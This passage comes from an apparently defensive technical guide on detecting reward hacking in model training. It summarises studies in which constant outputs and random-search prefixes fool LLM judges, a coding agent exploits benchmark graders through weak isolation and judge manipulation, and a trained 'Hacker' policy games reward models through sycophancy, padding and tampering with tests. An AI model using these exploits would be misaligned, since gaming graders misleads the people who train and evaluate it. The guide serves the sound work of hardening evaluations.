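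Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in SNLI, a widely used dataset. A model given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time, and adding the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%. The extra word let the model solve 15% of the examples that had seemed to require real understanding. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling.

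A trivial-strategy probe is an even narrower test than a hypothesis-only model, since most probes use no part of the task. If a probe earns no reward, that shows only that its output doesn't work on those tasks. The grader may still reward an output that combines some detail of the task with a phrase that raises the judge's score, just as the code words mattered only together.

Adding more probes helps, but Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every way to cheat. They give the example of SWAG, a dataset whose designers selected wrong answers to fool a set of simple models. A stronger model, BERT, later solved it easily. The filtering had made the dataset hard for the models used as filters, but not necessarily for others.

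Finding a shortcut also doesn't prove that a model will take it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this argument about shortcuts in data. Similarly, the original judge of Huang and colleagues accepted many worthless answers, but the policy trained against it never exploited this weakness.

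## How can the search go beyond fixed probes?

Nobody can list every worthless output in advance, but a program can search for some that are missing from the list. The simplest search submits the same output to every task, as a probe does, and uses the grader's verdicts to improve that output.

### Optimising a constant answer

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this on three popular benchmarks for chat models in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. For each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge, GPT-4-1106-preview, picks the better of two answers, one from a reference model and one from the model under test. The main score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted because judges tend to prefer longer answers. Arena-Hard-Auto works similarly with 500 instructions, and MT-Bench scores each of 80 answers out of 10.

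The researchers submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction. Their first texts, which praised themselves or asked for a high mark, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. A tester who tried only these texts would have found nothing wrong with the judge.

They then wrote a constant that imitates the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge compares two invented empty answers instead of the real ones. Finally, they put a string of tokens in front of the constant and improved the string by random search. The program changed some of the tokens, ran the judge again, and kept the change if the judge had become more likely to choose the constant. For AlpacaEval 2.0, this took 384 steps on ten instructions from a public dataset, with none from the benchmark itself.

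| Answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant built by hand | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| The same constant after random search | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified model before October 2024 | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

Results with other judges show that a judge can resist a handwritten probe and still be exploitable. With Llama 3 70B as the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, the handwritten constant won 0.4% of comparisons, while a constant found by a longer search won 95.1%. Llama 3 70B agreed with human preferences about as often as GPT-4 did (68.8% against 69.2%).

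Keeping the judge's prompt secret did not help much. Zheng and colleagues ran the search on four paraphrases of the prompt with Llama 3 8B as the judge, and the output it found still won 92.1% of comparisons under the official prompt. A filter for improbable text also failed, because the constant built by hand was not improbable enough to be rejected.

These scores are for a judge from 2023, and a newer judge or a different prompt could give very different ones. But the design still relies entirely on the judge for scoring. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* describes Arena-Hard as a static set of 500 items with a language-model judge and no human labels.

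An optimised constant shows trainers how badly a judge can fail, but that failure may be far worse than any that training would uncover. The constant is a long imitation of the judge's prompt, and a policy that has never seen that prompt is very unlikely to write it. *AdvJudge-Zero* searches for strings that models are likely to write, so it is a better guide to what a policy might find.

### Having an agent attack the grader

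Searching over strings tests only how the grader handles text. BenchJack, the audit system that Wang and colleagues published with their checklist, uses a coding agent to read the grader's source code and attack it. The agent, Claude Code in their tests, works in three stages:

1. It finds the scoring code and the task files, and traces every route by which a tested model's output reaches the grader.
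2. It looks for eight classes of flaw and records the affected tasks, the severity and the relevant lines of code. Conventional code scanners help with patterns that are easy to recognise.
3. It writes an exploit, runs it and revises it until it can't gain credit on any more tasks.

The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a tested model. The agent may not edit the benchmark beforehand. Without these rules, a high score would show only that someone with control of the computer can change the result.

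The table lists the eight classes, with the fixed probes from the earlier list that have some chance of revealing each.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Probe that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent can alter files or programs that the grader uses | None |
| Leaked answers | The agent can reach the answer key | None |
| Code execution | The grader runs the agent's text as code | Unclosed bracket, if it causes an error |
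| Judge manipulation | The judge treats text in the answer as instructions | None |
| Loose matching | The grader accepts any text containing the answer | List of all likely answers |
| Scoring gaps | Part of the scoring code gives credit without a real check | Blank or do-nothing agent |
| Trusted output | The grader relies on a log or result file that the agent could have written | None |
| Excess permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | None |

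The checklist's null agent tests only for scoring gaps. It earns no credit from most of the other flaws, because an agent has to read or change something to exploit them.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and built a working exploit for each benchmark. On nine, the exploit got credit for 90% to 100% of the tasks without solving any. On the tenth, AgentBench, it passed 300 of 903 tasks, all in the database section. Running the exploits confirmed the flaws they used, but many of the 219 are supported only by the agent's reading of the code.

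Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how serious they are. Relatively few flaws came from poor isolation, but just one of these could often expose a whole benchmark. Scoring gaps were common, though exploiting them usually required a separate exploit for each task.

### Patching and searching again

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark and ran BenchJack again on the patched versions. It found a new exploit in every one.

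| Benchmark | Tasks exploited at first | Tasks exploited after one patch |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

The patches' success depended mostly on whether the agent could still alter the results that the grader read. The patches to SWE-bench Verified banned particular files that could interfere with the tests, so the new exploit used a file not on the list. The patches to SWE-bench Pro also made the working folder read-only, cut off the network and moved the program that interprets test results out of the agent's container. The new exploit worked on some of the benchmark's Python projects but on none of those in other languages.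 On FrontierSWE, the agent and the grader still shared one environment, and patching did not change the total.

The researchers continued with the four benchmarks at the bottom of the table. After three rounds of patching, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in OSWorld or WebArena. A more capable agent might still find exploits in those two.

Simple probes could have found the exploits that remained on OSWorld and WebArena after the first patch. The OSWorld patch required an agent to take at least three other actions before it could get credit for declaring failure, but an agent that waited three times and then declared failure still passed 29 tasks. On WebArena, 52 tasks still accepted the fixed list of numbers and yes-or-no words. It therefore makes sense to rerun the simple probes after every patch and to add slightly longer versions of any that the patch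 blocked.

An audit can find exploits that no policy would find, since the coding agent reads the grader's source and a policy usually doesn't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some might be hard for a model to construct. Still, a trainer can fix a serious flaw without first knowing how likely the policy is to find it. Wang and colleagues also warn that an audit costs more for a larger benchmark.

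### Training a policy to cheat

A more direct way to learn which exploits a policy might find is to train a policy to look for them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer.

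Their method trains two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model that starts from the same point as the policy the researchers intend to train. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score, and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

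R + 0.5 × ln(A),

where R is the reward model's score. An answer with A = 0.9 loses about 0.05, and one with A = 0.1 loses about 1.15, so the Hacker gains most from answers that score well without looking suspicious to the Auditor. A further penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but a high-scoring answer from the Hacker may simply be good. To tell them apart, the researchers compare it with two existing answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. They compute

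S = (1 − C) × G.

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, and is zero if it doesn't. C is close to 1 if, in the activations, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. When G is 1, an answer with a C of 0.9 gets an S of only 0.1, while an answer with a C of 0.1 gets an S of 0.9 and is a likely exploit.

Once the Auditor works, the researchers freeze it and train the real policy on R × A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploitative ones. The reward model's scores barely separated the two groups, at 0.91 and 0.89. If γ is 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%.

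The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means hard-coding expected outputs or tampering with tests.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Auditor used during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
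| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The fourth column shows the usual repair, in which a trainer collects exploits and fixes the grader once. This helped in every case. Using the Auditor during training helped more, but almost one program in five still gamed the tests.

The method applies less widely than these figures suggest. The Auditor needs the reward model's activations, so it can't protect a rule-based grader or a commercial judge with hidden internals. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length was little better than chance at detecting gamed code. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also discourages degenerate outputs, so the Hacker does not search for blanks or repeated symbols and does not replace the trivial probes. The whole procedure took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

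A trainer could use the Hacker without the Auditor, since any grader that returns a reward can be used to train a policy to exploit it. The trainer would then need another way to recognise which rewarded answers are exploits.

### Short pilot runs

A pilot run briefly trains the intended policy with the intended grader, while an independent and preferably stronger check grades a sample of the same outputs. The check does not affect the reward, so training does not push the policy towards outputs that the check scores too highly.

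A pilot run may need several hundred steps, because in the runs by Huang and colleagues and by Helff and colleagues, the training reward diverged from the stronger check only after about 200 to 450 steps.

One pilot may also miss a failure that depends on chance. If half of all runs collapse, as they did on MATH in *AdvJudge-Zero*, a single pilot has a 50% chance of missing the collapse, and three pilots with different seeds have a 12.5% chance of all missing it.

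A trainer can learn more from a short pilot by choosing conditions in which exploits spread faster, such as hard problems. The trainer can also briefly fine-tune the model to write suspicious strings, as Lyu and colleagues did, and then see whether reinforcement learning makes them more common. If a planted string spreads, the grader has a flaw that training can exploit, although the real policy might never have written that string.

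The independent check must not share the grader's weakness. GPT-4o, for example, would be a poor second judge for a policy that has learned to write "Let's solve this problem step by step," because GPT-4o can also accept that phrase as a correct answer. A different kind of check is safer, such as running code against a larger set of tests or renaming the objects in a rule-finding task. If there are only a few dozen outputs per checkpoint, a person can read them.

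### Turning training outputs into probes

Outputs from a pilot or an earlier run are the best source of new probes, because a policy has already shown that it can produce them. The conversion takes four steps:

1. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), store a sample of outputs with their tasks and rewards.
2. Pick out the outputs that the training grader accepted and the independent check rejected, and read them to make sure that the check was right.
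3. Cut each one down for as long as the grader still accepts it.
4. Submit what is left on every other task.

Suppose the grader accepts 600 of 1,000 outputs at step 200, but the check rejects 40 of those 600. Suppose also that 25 of the 40 give no answer and end with "The result follows directly." If the grader accepts that sentence alone on 45% of the word problems and on no other problems, the sentence becomes a new constant probe. Its acceptance rate is below the policy's overall average of 60%, but if the policy solves only 30% of the word problems, training will favour the sentence on those problems.

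Each of the other 15 outputs passes only on its own task, so none of them works as a constant probe. The trainer can still store each output with its task and submit the pair again whenever the grader changes.

The trainer should also read the highest-scoring outputs, even when no independent check has flagged them. Among the responses Beigi and colleagues examined that had a reward above 0.85, exploits outnumbered genuine answers by 74 to 32 for sycophancy, 109 to 10 for length and 303 to 2 for code. A trainer who read ten of the top-scoring programs would almost certainly have noticed the exploits.

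Replaying old outputs also helps a detector keep recognising exploits that the policy has stopped using. Beigi and colleagues stored up to 1,000 of the Hacker's past answers and mixed them into the Auditor's training. When the store held only 250 answers, the final policy gamed the tests in 25.0% of programs, compared with 18.4% when it held 1,000. Doubling the store to 2,000 made almost no difference.

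They removed answers from the store once the Auditor recognised them easily, which makes sense when each example adds training time. A set of probes should keep such answers, because rerunning an old probe takes little compute and a change to the grader can bring back an old weakness.

### Signals that call for a recheck

During the full run, a trainer can't check every output independently, so it helps to know when to look more closely.

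A sudden fall in output length, as in the run that ended in "Thought process:", is the easiest signal to monitor. But length can also fall because the policy has learned to be concise, and some exploits increase it. Ordinary training more than doubled the length of the summaries in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, so a sharp change in either direction is worth investigating.

The distance from the starting model is another common signal. Trainers usually measure it as

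D = the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the policy's outputs,

where π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives to an output and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. D also grows when the policy learns something useful, and it can be slow to show an exploit. Suppose a worthless output starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and nothing else about the policy changes. When it makes up 1% of outputs, D is only about 0.04. When it makes up half, D is about 3.9.

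Counting repeated outputs would reveal this exploit much sooner. In a step with 8,192 samples, an exploit used in 1% of them would produce about 82 identical answers. Counting would miss an exploit that needs different text for every task, such as listing labels.

The averages are slow to reveal an exploit because it usually begins in a small part of the policy's outputs. Beigi and colleagues found that as training went on, a growing share of outputs moved into a region of high reward and suspicious activations, reaching 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for code. This partial shift also helps explain why penalising distance is a blunt defence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty lowered sycophancy from 67.6% to 53.8% but also reduced helpfulness by 9 points.

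The most informative signal is a gap between the training reward and the independent check on the same outputs. Unlike length and distance, this gap reflects outside information about which answers are right, so even a small gap is worth investigating if it grows from one checkpoint to the next.

The gap between reward and true performance opens at different times for different exploits. In the runs by Beigi and colleagues, the two rose together for a long time before diverging in the case of sycophancy. For length, performance peaked early and then declined while reward kept rising. For code, the two diverged earliest and most abruptly, and performance fell below its level before training. Checks therefore need to be frequent at the start of training and continue until the end.

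If a check finds an exploit, the trainer should stop the run, turn the exploiting outputs into probes, repair the grader and return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Main cost | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes | Thousands of verdicts, often within an hour | Known worthless outputs, and the tasks that accept them | Any output or action not on the list |
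| Optimised constants | Thousands of calls to the judge | Weak judges that reject every handwritten probe | Exploits that involve files, tools or a real answer |
| Automated audit | A coding agent's time, and running the exploits | Flaws in isolation, permissions and scoring code | Flaws the agent doesn't notice, and which flaws a policy will use |
| Pilot training | Part of a training run, repeated for several seeds | Exploits that this policy can reach early | Late or rare exploits, and any that fool the independent check |
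| Monitoring | An independent grade for a sample at each checkpoint | Exploits that have begun to spread | Exploits too rare for the sample, until they spread |

Fixed probes should come first, because there is little point in running a pilot for days if the grader accepts an empty output. If the agent can run code or change files, an audit should come next, because the flaws it finds can make every task exploitable at once. If the grader only compares short answers, there is much less to audit, and a pilot is a better use of the time.

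Monitoring is useful whatever the earlier tests found, but it detects an exploit only after the policy has started to use it. If a trainer checks a random sample of 100 accepted outputs at each checkpoint, an exploit that appears in 1% of accepted outputs will be missed about 37% of the time. If it has grown to 5% by the next checkpoint, that check will miss it less than 1% of the time.
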